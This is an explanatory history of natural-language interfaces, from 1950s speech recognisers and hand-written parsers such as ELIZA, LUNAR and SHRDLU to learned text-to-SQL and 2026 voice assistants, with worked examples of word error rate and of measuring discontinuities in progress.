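# Gradual and sudden progress in natural-language interfaces, from 1960s text parsers to modern speech and chat systems

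## What a natural-language interface does and what counts as a sudden advance

A natural-language interface lets people use a computer by typing or speaking ordinary language instead of using commands, forms or menus. To set a morning alarm, for example, someone can type or say "Wake me tomorrow at 6" instead of opening a clock program, finding the right screen and turning a dial to 6:00. Natural-language interfaces include programs that answer typed questions from a database, dictation software, phone assistants, and chat systems such as ChatGPT. Their history runs from a 1952 machine that could distinguish ten spoken digits to chat systems with more than a billion users.

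The history of natural-language interfaces can look like gradual progress or a few sudden advances, depending on what one measures and how. Deciding between the two requires some understanding of how an interface works and a way to calculate how far a new system exceeded the earlier trend.

### One request, from sound to reply

When someone speaks the alarm request to a phone, the microphone produces a waveform, which a speech recogniser has to turn into words. *Automatic Speech Recognition*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook on language processing (2026), describes the usual modern method. Software represents every ten milliseconds of sound as a list of numbers, roughly the energy in each band of pitch. Two seconds of speech make about 200 such lists. The recogniser must produce five words from them, although nothing in the sound marks where one word stops and the next begins.

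The software must then turn the words into a meaning that a computer can act on. Another chapter by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems*, works through this request. The software first identifies the domain, which here is alarm clocks rather than flights or calendars. It then picks out the intent, which is the action the user wants (setting an alarm), and the slots, which are the details the action requires (here only a time). Finally, it converts "tomorrow at 6" into a calendar date and 06:00.

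The simplest way to do this is a hand-written pattern that looks for "wake me", "set an alarm" or "get me up". It fails when somebody types "I have to be out of bed by 6". An interface's coverage is the range of wordings and subjects it can handle, and such patterns extend it one phrase at a time. Most systems instead use a model trained on sentences in which people labelled every word. The model can then pick out San Francisco as the destination and Monday afternoon as the departure time. Many older typed systems relied on a parser, a program that works out the structure of a sentence so that the computer can act on it.

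Once the interface has the details of the alarm, it only has to send a command to the clock. If the user had said just "Wake me tomorrow", the time slot would be empty. The interface keeps a record of what the user has asked for so far, called the dialogue state, and a component called the dialogue policy chooses what to do next, which here is to ask for the time. The policy also decides when to check that the system has understood. Recognisers can attach a confidence score to a transcript, and Jurafsky and Martin describe a scheme with three thresholds. Below the lowest, the system rejects the request. Between the lowest and the middle one, it reads the request back and waits for a yes or no. Between the middle and the highest, it includes what it heard in its next question ("When do you want to travel to Shanghai?"), and above the highest it acts without checking. Reading everything back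 makes mistakes easy to correct, but it is slow and awkward.

Finally, the system chooses what information to give in reply and uses a template or a trained model to put it into a sentence. A synthesiser then turns the sentence into speech. A typed interface works the same way, but without the recogniser and the synthesiser.

These jobs need not be done by separate programs. *Voice agents*, a guide for programmers from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes three arrangements. The first is a chain like the one just described, which turns speech into text, passes it to a text-based agent and turns the reply into speech. The second is a single model that takes in audio, decides what to do and produces speech. The third uses GPT‑Live, a voice model launched on 8 July 2026 (*Introducing GPT‑Live*), which takes in and produces speech at the same time and hands harder work to a separate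 model. *Continuous voice interaction with GPT‑Live*, by the OpenAI engineers Uberti and Malkani, explains that it replaced a tiny model that guessed when the user had finished speaking. The tiny model cut people off when it guessed too soon and made the reply sluggish when it guessed too late.

Even for GPT-Live, the programmers' guide recommends testing recognition, timing and the outcome of the task separately. For a booking assistant, that means listening to the spoken confirmation and checking the calendar.

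### Technique, performance, usefulness and adoption

Four things can change in an interface, often at different speeds. Technique is the method inside the system. Measured performance is its score on a fixed test. Usefulness is whether it lets people do something faster or better than they otherwise could, or something they otherwise couldn't do at all. Adoption is how many people use it.

Slot-filling came into wide use decades after it was developed. Jurafsky and Martin trace it to GUS, a travel-planning program of 1977, and date its wide commercial use to around 2010, when it appeared in Apple's Siri and other assistants. Siri was new to its users, though an engineer could call its design thirty years old.

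Performance is also an imperfect guide to usefulness. Jurafsky and Martin put the accuracy of Audrey, the digit recogniser that Bell Laboratories built in 1952, at 97% to 99%, while Spicer (2021), in *Audrey, Alexa, Hal, and More*, a history for the Computer History Museum, gives 90%. But Audrey recognised only ten words from one voice and needed a six-foot rack of electronics, so it probably had little practical use. By contrast, Jurafsky and Martin consider recognisers in the 2020s good enough for many practical tasks, even though transcribing any speaker in any environment is far from solved. Spicer adds that progress in speech recognition has typically come along different dimensions at different rates, so performance has several measures, including the size of the vocabulary, the number of voices, and whether the speaker has to pause between words.

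Adoption is also easy to confuse with release. Apple (2026) announced Siri AI, a rebuilt assistant that holds conversations and carries out actions across apps, on 8 June. Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026) gave the date of its public debut. International Business Times Australia's *Apple Releases iOS 27 With Long-Awaited Siri AI Overhaul* reported that the assistant launched as an English-only beta that users had to switch on, some after joining a waitlist. The release date is therefore a poor guide to how many people use the assistant.

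*OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists OpenAI's user counts for ChatGPT, which launched on 30 November 2022: 100 million weekly users a year later, 400 million in February 2025, 800 million that October and 1.2 billion by autumn 2026. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) reported more than 1 billion active users on 31 July. This growth is good evidence that people found the product worth using, but it doesn't show whether the underlying models had improved suddenly or had gradually become good enough that ordinary people began to care.

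Twelve dates give the outline of the history.

| Date | Milestone | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1952 | Bell Laboratories' Audrey recognises spoken digits from one voice | Spicer |
| 1966 | Joseph Weizenbaum publishes ELIZA, a chat program that matches patterns in typed text | Jurafsky and Martin |
| 1976 | Harpy meets a US defence agency's goal of recognising 1,000 words | Spicer |
| 1977 | GUS plans travel by filling slots | Jurafsky and Martin |
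| c. 1985 | IBM's Tangora takes dictation with a vocabulary of up to 20,000 words | Spicer |
| 1987 | Sphinx recognises continuous speech without training on the speaker's voice | Spicer |
| 1997 | Dragon NaturallySpeaking brings continuous dictation to consumers' computers | Spicer |
| c. 2010 | Slot-filling comes into wide commercial use in phone assistants such as Siri | Jurafsky and Martin |
| 2017 | Speech recognisers built on deep neural networks reach an error rate of about 5% | Spicer |
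| November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT | IT之家 |
| July 2026 | OpenAI launches GPT-Live, which takes in and produces speech at once | OpenAI |
| September 2026 | Apple releases Siri AI as a beta | International Business Times Australia |

The entries mix the four kinds of change. GUS was a new technique, the 2017 entry is a test score, and NaturallySpeaking is there largely because it sold well. A list of firsts also cannot show whether progress was steady, because it has no common scale for comparing the step from Harpy to Tangora with the step from Tangora to Sphinx. That comparison requires a quantity measured in the same way for years. Candidates include perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text, and word error rate for speech recognition.

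### Word error rate

To score a recogniser, one lines up its output with a correct transcript and counts the smallest number of word changes that separate them. A wrong word is a substitution, an added word an insertion and a missing word a deletion. Then:

word error rate = 100 × (substitutions + insertions + deletions) ÷ (words in the correct transcript)

Suppose the user says "wake me tomorrow at six", which is five words.

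| Recogniser's output | Errors | Word error rate | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| wake me tomorrow at ten | 1 substitution | 1/5 = 20% | wrong |
| wake me up tomorrow at six | 1 insertion | 1/5 = 20% | right |
| wake tomorrow six | 2 deletions | 2/5 = 40% | probably right |

The measure gives every word the same weight, so the transcript with the worst score may still result in the right alarm, while one with a better score results in an alarm four hours late. Jurafsky and Martin report that researchers generally would like a measure that gives more weight to "Tuesday" than to "of", but have struggled to agree on one that suits every use.

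In one worked example, a telephone caller said "I um the phone is I left the portable phone upstairs last night", and the recogniser's output began "I got it to the fullest I love to portable". The full transcript had six substitutions, three insertions and one deletion against thirteen spoken words, a word error rate of 76.9%. The rate can exceed 100% because insertions count as errors. If someone says "stop" and the transcript reads "it's a top", the rate is 300%.

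Scoring rules also affect the error rate. Evaluators commonly remove filler words before they count, and removing the "um" from the telephone example leaves ten errors over twelve words, which raises the rate to 83%. The choice of recording matters far more, so an error rate means little without the name of the test. For systems of about 2023 and 2024, Jurafsky and Martin list error rates of 1.4% on clearly read audiobooks and 25.5% on dinner parties recorded with distant microphones.

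### Measuring a jump in years

A drop from 18% to 12.6% would be startling in a field where errors usually fall by a tenth each year, and routine in one where they fall by a third. So the size of a jump has to take account of the pace before it. AI Impacts (2019), a research group that went looking for abrupt jumps in the history of technology, does this by measuring in years:

discontinuity = date on which the old trend would have reached the new value − actual date

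The group calculates how many years the progress since the last record would have taken at the past rate, then subtracts the years that actually passed. It calls a jump "substantial" if the result is at least ten years and "large" if it is at least a hundred.

Here is an invented case. A recogniser's error falls by 10% a year, and last year's best system stood at 20%, so the trend predicts 18% this year. A new system arrives at 12.6%, which is 30% below the prediction. How long would the old trend have needed to get from 18% to 12.6%? Each year multiplies the error by 0.9, so the answer is the n for which 0.9ⁿ = 0.7:

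n = ln(0.7) ÷ ln(0.9) ≈ 3.4 years

Any system with an error rate 30% below this trend is 3.4 years early, whatever the starting error rate. The number of years does depend on how fast errors were already falling. If they had been falling by only 3% a year, the same improvement would put the system ln(0.7) ÷ ln(0.97), or 11.7 years, ahead of the trend and would count as substantial.

A straight line that falls two percentage points every year fits the one-year drop from 20% to the predicted 18% equally well. Against that line, the new system is 5.4 points ahead, or 2.7 years (5.4 ÷ 2). The two curves diverge further as errors shrink. The straight line reaches zero in nine years, so even a perfect recogniser released today would be only nine years early, whereas the exponential never reaches zero, so the same recogniser would be infinitely early. Real cases can be just as sensitive to the choice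 of curve. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) puts the steamship *Great Eastern* about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that was already rising steeply.

By this definition, a sudden improvement can also have a discontinuity of zero. If the error rate stays at 20% for five years and then drops overnight to 11.8%, users would notice a leap, but the new rate is only what a steady 10% reduction each year would have produced.

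An acceleration, unlike a single jump, is a lasting increase in the rate of progress. Suppose that no remarkable system appears, but errors begin to fall by 20% a year instead of 10%. After one year the field is 1.1 years ahead of the old trend, which would attract no attention. After three years it is about 3.4 years ahead, the same lead as the jump produced in a day, and the lead keeps growing. After a pure jump, errors go back to falling by 10% a year from their new, lower level. A jump can also be the first sign of an acceleration, and it takes a few years of data after a release to tell which has happened. AI Impacts' researchers will redraw the trend after several surprisingly fast years.

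All of this assumes a trend clear enough to extrapolate, so the group calls a jump "robust" only when a researcher judges that it clearly departs from an established trend. Old records of language technology are often too sparse to establish one. For example, Audrey's error rate was 10% according to Spicer but at most 3% according to Jurafsky and Martin. If error rates fall by 10% a year, that difference equals more than eleven years of progress.

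## Typed English and hand-written rules, from the 1960s to the 1990s

There is even less evidence about how well typed interfaces performed than there is for Audrey. From the 1960s to the early 1990s, programmers wrote nearly all of the rules for these interfaces by hand, and few people tested them on a fixed set of questions. The evidence for whether they improved steadily or in jumps comes from how they worked, a handful of tests, and what happened when companies tried to sell them.

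### ELIZA's keywords and templates

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA in the mid-1960s. It works from a script, a list of keywords that each have patterns and reply templates. The best-known script, DOCTOR, imitates a psychotherapist who turns a patient's remarks into questions.

*ELIZA Reanimated* (Lane, Hay and colleagues, 2025) includes a session that shows how the rules work. When somebody types "your spoon is too big", the program finds the keyword "your" and changes it to "my", because a reply has to reverse the speakers. It then compares the sentence with the pattern (0 MY 0), in which each 0 stands for any number of words. This splits the sentence into three parts: nothing, "my", and "spoon is too big". The program takes the next template on the list for that pattern and replaces the number in it with the matching part. "REALLY, MY 3" produces "Really, my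 spoon is too big". "WHAT ABOUT YOUR OWN 3" would work if the user had mentioned only a spoon, but here it produces "What about your own spoon is too big". The program can't detect the mistake, because it contains no grammar and no information about spoons. When a sentence contains several keywords, the one with the highest rank decides the reply.

For decades nobody could check how the original program behaved. In 2021 Jeff Shrager, who had written a popular imitation, and the archivist Myles Crowley found a printout of the code, which MIT's libraries catalogue as Weizenbaum (1965), *Computer conversations, 1965*. In December 2024 Lane and colleagues got it running on an emulated IBM 7094, the model of computer Weizenbaum used, with about 96% of the code unchanged. With the script Weizenbaum published in 1966, the program reproduced the published conversation almost exactly. It had trouble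 with two remarks because the script relied on features that this early version lacked. It also cannot give up on one keyword and try the next, as the published version could, and it crashes when the user types a number, as in "you are 999 today".

The printout also contains a complete teaching mode, which the 1966 paper barely mentions. Users could type a plus sign mid-conversation and then add keywords, rewrite replies or change a keyword's rank, though each lesson added only one more pattern. The teaching mode explains the program's name, since the Eliza of *Pygmalion* learns to speak like a duchess.

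Weizenbaum made ELIZA a therapist because a therapist can ask about anything without seeming ignorant. Winograd (1971), in *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program*, complained that its answers were often silly or meaningless, but the program still spread widely. Bernie Cosell, a programmer at the research firm Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), wrote a copy in the language Lisp that circulated over the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. In 1977, just as home computers were arriving, a hobbyists' magazine printed Shrager's version in BASIC, which was a couple of pages long. Hundreds of imitations followed, with no advance in the technique.

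### From BASEBALL to LUNAR

A program that imitates a therapist can repeat the user's words back, but a question about how much aluminium a rock contains needs a number as its answer. A database front end turns such a question into a formal query, an exact instruction that the database software can carry out. In their survey *Natural language interfaces to databases*, Copestake and Sparck Jones (1990) count BASEBALL, which Bert Green and colleagues described in 1961, among the earliest of these front ends.

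BASEBALL held one season of American League results. It reduced each question to a list of attributes and values, so that "Where did the Red Sox play on July 7?" became Team = Red Sox, Month = July, Day = 7, Place = ?. The program searched for games that matched the known values and returned the missing one. The list resembles the slots that GUS and Siri later filled. The list could not represent "and", "or", "not" or "most", so users had to keep to simple questions.

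LUNAR, which William Woods and colleagues at BBN began in 1970, covered far more of English. NASA wanted geologists to be able to consult a table of about 13,000 chemical analyses of the Apollo 11 moon rocks. Woods recalled to the journalist Johnson (*Solving the Problem of Meaning*, 1985) that each new question took a Fortran programmer who knew the layout of the tables. The database listed aluminium as AL2O3, for example, and high-alkali rocks as TYPEAS. LUNAR's dictionary of about 3,500 words contained these codes, so geologists didn't have to know them.

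Woods (1978), in *Semantics and Quantification in Natural Language Question Answering*, follows one question through the system: "What is the average modal plagioclase concentration for lunar samples that contain rubidium?" Modal plagioclase concentration is the share of a rock made up of the mineral plagioclase.

The first stage was the parser, an augmented transition network made up of states joined by arrows. Each arrow let the parser move on if the next word or phrase was of the right kind. The parser also recorded what it found, such as whether the subject was plural, and could revise these records later. Johnson compares the process to finding a way through a maze. For the plagioclase question, the result was a tree with "the average" at the head of the subject. The concentrations were attached below the average, the samples below the concentrations, and the clause about rubidium below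 the samples. The parser also replaced the word "that" with "samples", so the next stage could identify what contained the rubidium.

The second stage turned the tree into a query. Each rule pairs a pattern in the tree with a piece of query containing gaps. At "concentration", LUNAR tries the rule for ordinary concentrations, rejects it because of the word "modal", and settles on a rule for minerals in whole samples. That rule looks for a mineral and a sample. If the geologist hadn't mentioned any samples, it would have assumed every sample. The dictionary supplies the codes PLAG and RB. Other rules fill the remaining gaps until the pieces fit inside one another:

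| Piece of the query | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| (SEQ SAMPLES) | goes through all the samples in the database |
| (CONTAIN X13 (QUOTE RB)) | keeps a sample, here called X13, only if it contains rubidium |
| (DATALINE X13 OVERALL (QUOTE PLAG)) | finds the lines that give that sample's overall plagioclase content |
| UNION | pools the lines from all the samples it kept |
| AVERAGE | calculates their average |
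| (PRINTOUT X11) | prints the result, here called X11 |

In the third stage, the computer ran the query as a program and printed the average. Woods shows the printed answer to a related question about the average aluminium concentration in each type C rock. The averages alone would not have shown which rock each belonged to. LUNAR checked whether the value depended on something that varied, in this case the rock, and printed each sample number with its average: 12.48% for S10018, 12.80% for S10019 and 12.82% for S10021.

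This design let LUNAR answer questions that combined conditions in ways nobody had anticipated, as long as it had rules for each part. Woods had also tried the interpretation method on airline timetables and the parser's own grammar, though the airline version never had a real database.

### SHRDLU's world of blocks

SHRDLU, the program in Winograd's MIT thesis, was the most impressive demonstration of these years. Users typed instructions to a simulated robot with one hand and one eye, which moved toy blocks on a display screen. The program could find a block bigger than the one in the robot's hand and put it in a box. It could also answer questions about when and why it had picked something up, and it accepted new facts, such as that the user liked blocks that were not red.

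Winograd argued that grammar alone can't settle what a sentence means. If city councillors refuse a group of women a permit because "they feared violence", "they" means the councillors, but if the reason is that "they advocated revolution", "they" means the women. Readers need some knowledge of councillors to work this out. SHRDLU therefore combined grammar, meaning and reasoning, so that each could use the others partway through a sentence. The method worked well for blocks because the program had a detailed model of everything on the table and could check an ambiguous phrase against it, but no one could write such a model for city politics.

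SHRDLU's language programs may not have been general even for blocks, though Winograd thought they were independent of the subject. S. R. Petrick, who was studying the abilities of such systems in 1976, combined sentence constructions from SHRDLU's published dialogue into new sentences, without adding any words or concepts. Winograd thought the program could process only a few of these sentences. Tennant (1980), in *Evaluation of Natural Language Processors*, quotes Petrick's verdict that the coverage was "spotty". Most of the constructions had appeared in the dialogue at least once, but that did not mean they would work wherever a user might need them.

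### Rules written for one subject

LADDER, a front end for US Navy databases from the late 1970s, deliberately gave up some generality. Its semantic grammar used categories from the subject matter instead of nouns and verbs. A rule might read "what is the [attribute] of [ship]", where an attribute can be "owner" or "nationality" and a ship can be "the Pecos". A question that matches the rule gives the program both the ship and the fact to look up, so parsing and interpretation happen together. LADDER also accepted fragments. According to Thompson, Ross and colleagues in *Building Usable Menu-Based Natural Language Interfaces To Databases*, a user who had asked for ships in the Mediterranean faster than 50 knots could type "30 knots" to repeat the search with the new speed.

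But each rule covers only the wordings its author thought of. Tennant lists questions that navy researchers tried on LADDER. LADDER accepted "What is the distance from PECOS to Honolulu" but rejected the same question without the word "the". It also accepted "What is the distance between PECOS and Honolulu" but failed if the user put Honolulu first. The rules were also no use outside their subject, since a "ship" category doesn't help with hospital records. Androutsopoulos, Ritchie and Thanisch note in *Natural Language Interfaces to Databases* (1995) that LADDER needed a different grammar for every new application.

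In text adventures, the player explores a world by typing commands and reading descriptions. *Adventure*, from the mid-1970s, took commands of one or two words, such as "get lamp". *Zork*, which programmers at MIT began in 1977, also accepted "put the lamp in the case". Its parser looked up each word in the game's vocabulary, discarded "the", and arranged the rest as a verb, an object, a preposition and a second object. It then checked that "put" could take that arrangement and searched for a lamp and a case among the things the player was carrying or could see. If only one object fitted each noun, the game ran its routine for putting things into containers. If a player typed "push button" in a room with several buttons, the game prompted the player to specify which one.

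This parser was much simpler than LUNAR's, but it suited its purpose. The program only had to represent a lamp as an object in the game with a location and a list of things the player could do to it. In 1990 Copestake and Sparck Jones judged adventure games the most successful use of natural-language interfaces so far. They explained that working out which commands the game accepts is part of the puzzle. Accountants looking up last month's sales have less patience for that kind of guessing.

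### LUNAR's test with geologists

Woods's team showed an early version of LUNAR at a lunar science conference in January 1971, for an hour or two a day over about three days. Woods reports that it answered 78% of the requests correctly. Another 12% failed because of clerical errors, such as mistakes in the dictionary, and 10% because of significant problems with parsing or interpretation. Tennant gives the total as 111 requests, which means about 87 correct answers, 13 clerical failures and 11 more serious ones.

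The team corrected the slips during the demonstration or soon afterwards, so Johnson counts about 90% as understood. The lower figure better describes the program the geologists used.

Nobody told the geologists how to phrase their questions before the test, which makes the result impressive for 1971. However, the team's figure excludes requests with comparatives, such as "more titanium than", because LUNAR couldn't yet handle them. It also excludes questions about things that weren't in the database. Tennant found that many people had asked questions before anyone could tell them what the database contained, and that the typist apparently didn't enter these into LUNAR.

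Sources disagree about who typed the questions. Vice's *How NASA's Forgotten Search Engine for Moon Rocks Boosted AI* says the geologists typed their own, but Tennant, working from the project's report, describes a typist assigned to the job. Woods's statement that the requests were entered exactly as people asked them fits the typist better. A typist removes misspellings and odd punctuation, and someone who speaks a question to a typist may also be less likely to refer back to an earlier answer. Tennant found no such references among the 22 example requests in the report. The 78% therefore measures how well the grammar and the rules of meaning handled suitable questions that someone else typed.

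People from other fields had more trouble. Johnson describes a psychology student who had to ask five questions to find one that LUNAR could handle. One was "What is the average weight of all your samples?" The grammar had no rule for "all your", the database held no weights, and the system could not represent ownership. Any one of these problems would have made the question fail. Geologists instinctively asked about things a geological database would contain, and Woods wrote that readers should take the statistics "with several grains of salt". LUNAR never went into regular service, so there is no later score to compare with the first.

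### Examples in place of measurements

LUNAR's test had faults, but most researchers didn't test their systems at all. Tennant went through the natural-language papers at two large artificial-intelligence conferences. In 1977, only 4 of the 42 papers attempted any evaluation beyond a few examples of success. In 1979, 35 of the 40 papers did not mention evaluation, and two of the five that did were papers on evaluation that Tennant had written or co-written. Researchers usually described a program and then listed about 20 sentences that it handled correctly, without reporting any failures or saying where the sentences came from.

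To show why this is misleading, Tennant printed twelve questions for PLANES and invited readers to guess which ones had worked. *The PLANES System*, by Waltz, Finin and colleagues, had presented PLANES as a natural-language front end for a large database of aircraft flight and maintenance records. It succeeded with five of the twelve, all of which came from published examples. "How many maintenances were performed between May 1 and 7, 1970" worked, but "How many flights did plane 3 perform in May" did not, because the rules took "perform" to refer to maintenance. PLANES could also handle a list of planes but not a list of dates, and nobody could have worked out these limits from the five successes.

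Published conversations have the same weakness. The designers of GUS, the 1977 travel planner, admitted that the one they published came from a researcher who knew what the program would accept. They warned that readers could much too easily conclude from it that GUS had solved more problems than it had.

Even a careful test could measure something other than how well a program understood English. For a test of LADDER, navy researchers recruited 13 people who knew search-and-rescue work. Participants received a description of the database in advance and then 90 minutes of training, including a long discussion of LADDER's syntax. They also wrote queries for 39 practice requests, and an expert criticised their queries. The test had 15 problems, which an expert could solve with 18 queries. The researchers lost one person's data and discarded the data of two others who had made little or no headway.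 Tennant objected to leaving those two out. He also argued that the training defeated the purpose of the test, because people already know English and the aim should be to find out whether the program can handle the English they use. In his view, the test measured how well people could learn the English that LADDER accepted.

Two years before Tennant's thesis, the researchers had explained in their own report that LADDER would certainly have done badly if its users had had no training, which is probably true. A result after 90 minutes of teaching is still useful to a navy that is willing to teach its staff, but it doesn't support the claim that anyone can sit down and ask a question.

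Tennant's remedy was to give people problems within the system's range but tell them nothing about how to phrase their questions. Tennant's test of PLANES was slightly less strict because, according to Thompson and colleagues, who included Tennant, users first attended a training session on what the system could and couldn't do. PLANES still failed on about a third of even the simple queries. Users became discouraged and stopped asking more difficult questions, many of which PLANES could have answered. They also could not solve many of the assigned problems, although the researchers had designed these to match queries that PLANES accepted.

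This finding explains more about the commercial failures that followed than any other evidence from these years. The error rate was one third, and users could not tell which inputs would fail, so they stopped relying on the system even for the inputs it could handle. The rate might look respectable beside LUNAR's 22%, but the two tests are too different to compare.

### Ovum's forecast and the products of the 1980s

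Companies began selling database front ends around the time of these tests. Intellect, which grew out of Larry Harris's ROBOT system, was the first widely available general-purpose product. Symantec's Q&A ran on personal computers and drew on Gary Hendrix's experience with LADDER. *An Overview of Computer-Based Natural Language Processing* (1983), a report for NASA, noted that commercial interfaces had recently entered the market and called the future bright for other applications too. In 1985 the consultancy Ovum predicted that by 1987 a natural-language interface "should be a standard option" for users of database software, with a reasonable choice of products.

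Only the part of Ovum's prediction about choice came true, and rather late. In 1995, Androutsopoulos and colleagues listed seven commercial products, one of which IBM had withdrawn in October 1992. But they found that people still regarded such interfaces as research or exotic systems, eight years after the date Ovum had given. Copestake and Sparck Jones had written in 1990 that practical use was "certainly not widespread", even though products had been on sale for a decade.

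Sales could also overstate the adoption of natural-language interfaces. Q&A sold well, but Copestake and Sparck Jones attributed this at least partly to its other features, which compared well with those of its competitors. Many buyers never took up the English interface.

Ovum's mistake was understandable, because a question in English can save a great deal of work. Copestake and Sparck Jones give the example "Who teaches Smith mathematics?", for a university database that has no entry for teaching. The computer has to find out which courses count as mathematics, which of them Smith takes and who lectures on them. That takes about ten lines of SQL, the standard query language, and whoever writes them has to know how the tables fit together. But nobody could be sure which English questions would work.

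#### Hidden coverage

Users cannot see which questions a natural-language interface can handle. A form shows what it accepts, and SQL has a manual, but a blank line on a screen seems to allow any question. Androutsopoulos and colleagues describe Masque, a system that could answer "What are the capitals of the countries bordering the Baltic and bordering Sweden?" A user would conclude that it could handle "and", but it failed if the user left out the second "bordering". Users are as likely to make the opposite error and, after one failure, give up on a whole class of questions that the system could have answered.

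When a question fails, it is also hard to tell whether the wording is wrong or the database lacks the information. Someone who asks about salaries might try five phrasings on a system that has no salary data, then give up on an answerable question about departments after one attempt. Some products printed a diagnosis, such as "unknown word", but a wrong answer is harder to notice than a failed question. Copestake and Sparck Jones found that Natural Language, the most ambitious product of 1990, would try to build a query from any input whose words it recognised, sometimes with strange results.

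Thompson and colleagues argue that the obvious fix, collecting the questions that failed and writing rules for them, could make matters worse, because each new rule covers one sentence but not others close to it. The limits of what the system understands become more irregular and harder to learn, an early form of what researchers call the habitability gap.

#### A new set of rules for each customer

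Every customer had a different database. Thompson and colleagues estimate that a specialist needed weeks to years to build an interface for one. Intellect was relatively quick to set up, taking a day for a bare-bones version and about a month for a finished one. But someone then had to update the rules as the database changed. Natural Language cost at least $5,000, plus $10,000 or more for the tools to adapt it to another database.

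The alternative to an English interface was a few days' training in SQL. Copestake and Sparck Jones thought that fitting a flexible English interface to a complex database would almost certainly take longer than learning the query language and require at least as much skill. The effort was easier to justify if hundreds of people would ask unpredictable questions. But many companies set up their databases to answer the same limited range of questions repeatedly, and a menu did that well.

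#### Forms and menus

Meanwhile, the alternatives improved. A user of a form-based system could find an employee's manager by typing the employee's name, such as Thompson, into a box, and the computer filled in the department, the telephone number and the manager. In query by example, users filled in a blank copy of a table and marked the column they wanted. Graphical systems let them link tables with a mouse. Androutsopoulos and colleagues write that the products probably failed to catch on mainly because of such competition and the inherent problems of English interfaces.

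Some questions, such as "Which department has no programmers?" or "Which supplier serves every department?", are easy to type in English and awkward to express on a form. But a form only had to be better for the questions people asked most often.

Thompson, Tennant and their colleagues at Texas Instruments dealt with the two worst problems of typed interfaces by giving up free typing. Their system, NLMENU, displayed menus of words and phrases, and the user built a sentence by choosing from them. After each choice, it offered only the words that could come next, so nobody could compose a question that the system would reject. The sentences were stilted ("Find parts whose part color is red"), but users could see exactly what the system would accept. The team also wrote a program that generated a new interface from a description of the database, which made rebuilding much less work.

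### What carried over

Methods of parsing and interpretation carried over best from one system to another. By 1978, according to Woods, many other systems were using augmented transition networks. Damerau reports in *The Derivation of Answers from Logical Forms in a Question Answering System* that IBM's TQA worked out its answers by the same basic method as LUNAR, generating candidates and testing each one. Programmers also shared code. CHAT-80, a front end from the early 1980s, circulated widely and became the basis of several other systems, including Masque. By 1990 general-purpose language tools had improved enough that a team could build a new front end with far less effort than a few years earlier.

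A system's coverage came from its dictionary, the rules connecting words to a particular database, and the facts about its subject, and these could not be carried over to a new subject. A dictionary entry for a geologist's "concentration", for example, is useless to a shipping clerk. When BBN moved IRUS, a front end of the 1980s, from its laboratory to a navy site, it could reuse the grammar. But Weischedel, Walker and colleagues explain in *Out of the Laboratory* that the navy also needed tools for building new dictionary entries and new case frames, which describe the roles that go with each verb. LADDER's semantic grammars were the extreme case because even the grammar was specific to one subject, and researchers gradually abandoned them as they turned to portable systems. SHRDLU combined language and reasoning closely, but it relied on a model of the blocks that had no equivalent for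 a company's accounts.

It is harder to say whether any of these systems was a sudden advance. Speed is the nearest thing to a measured trend. Johnson writes that some complex grammars of the mid-1960s could spend an hour on a simple sentence, that Woods's networks cut this to a minute, and that the systems of 1985 needed less than a second. The sixtyfold improvement from an hour to a minute took about five years and may well have been a jump, but these are a journalist's round numbers, and they don't separate better methods from faster computers. There is also no earlier trend to show how many years of progress the improvement was worth.

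There is not even a rough series of comparable figures for coverage. LUNAR, LADDER and PLANES were tested on different questions from differently prepared people, so no one can calculate how far one was ahead of another. The history is consistent with gradual improvement in the tools, even though builders had to start almost from scratch on each new subject. A striking demonstration such as SHRDLU could therefore look like a leap in computers' command of English, when much of its success came from the small size of its world. Developers still had to write rules for each database until researchers began to train programs to learn from examples how to translate questions into database queries.

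## Asking databases questions with learned models, from the 1990s to 2026

When a program learns from examples, people don't have to write its grammar. Instead, they write pairs of English questions and correct database queries, and the program learns to turn one into the other. At first, somebody still had to write new pairs for every database, so learning didn't by itself solve the problem that had held back the products of the 1980s. The need for new pairs mostly disappeared between 2018 and 2023. Progress in accuracy is harder to track because researchers have replaced the standard test several times and some of the answer keys contain many mistakes.

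### One question and its query

Researchers now call the task text-to-SQL. To compare interfaces, Affolter, Stockinger and Bernstein (2019), in *A Comparative Survey of Recent Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, made up a small film database. One question for it is "What are the movies with the actor Brad Pitt?" Four tables hold the answer, shown here with invented id numbers:

| Table | Columns | Example row |
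|---|---|---|
| Person | id, FirstName, LastName | 7, Brad, Pitt |
| Actor | actorId | 7 |
| Starring | movieId, actorId | 31, 7 |
| Movie | id, title | 31, Inglourious Basterds |

An SQL query for it, adapted from theirs, starts from the table of people:

```
SELECT title
FROM Person
JOIN Actor ON Actor.actorId = Person.id
JOIN Starring ON Starring.actorId = Actor.actorId
JOIN Movie ON Movie.id = Starring.movieId
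WHERE FirstName = 'Brad' AND LastName = 'Pitt'
```

The computer finds Brad Pitt in the Person table under number 7, finds 7 among the actors, follows it through Starring to film 31 and prints the title. The user mentioned none of these steps. The person or program writing the query must know that the name is stored in two columns and that the Starring table connects actors to films. Some questions also require definitions that the layout of the tables doesn't provide. "List all great movies" has a definite answer only because the designers defined a great movie as one with a rating of at least 8.

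### Learning from pairs

In 1996 John Zelle and Raymond Mooney described a program that learned to parse database questions through inductive logic programming, which derives logical rules from examples. Such programs, called learned semantic parsers, do the same job as LUNAR's hand-written rules. A common test for them was GeoQuery, a set of questions about American geography such as "give me the cities in virginia?" Affolter and colleagues sorted a 250-question version by difficulty. About 88% of the questions required little more than filtering the data, as in the Virginia example, or finding the highest value of something. None involved a date or a range of numbers.

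GeoQuery also had just one database. A parser could learn from its training pairs what counted as a "major river", and the test questions would be about the same rivers. To move the parser to hospital records, a specialist who knew the query language and the hospital's tables had to write new training pairs. That is probably easier than writing a grammar, but Affolter and colleagues noted in 2019 that learned systems usually needed a lot of examples.

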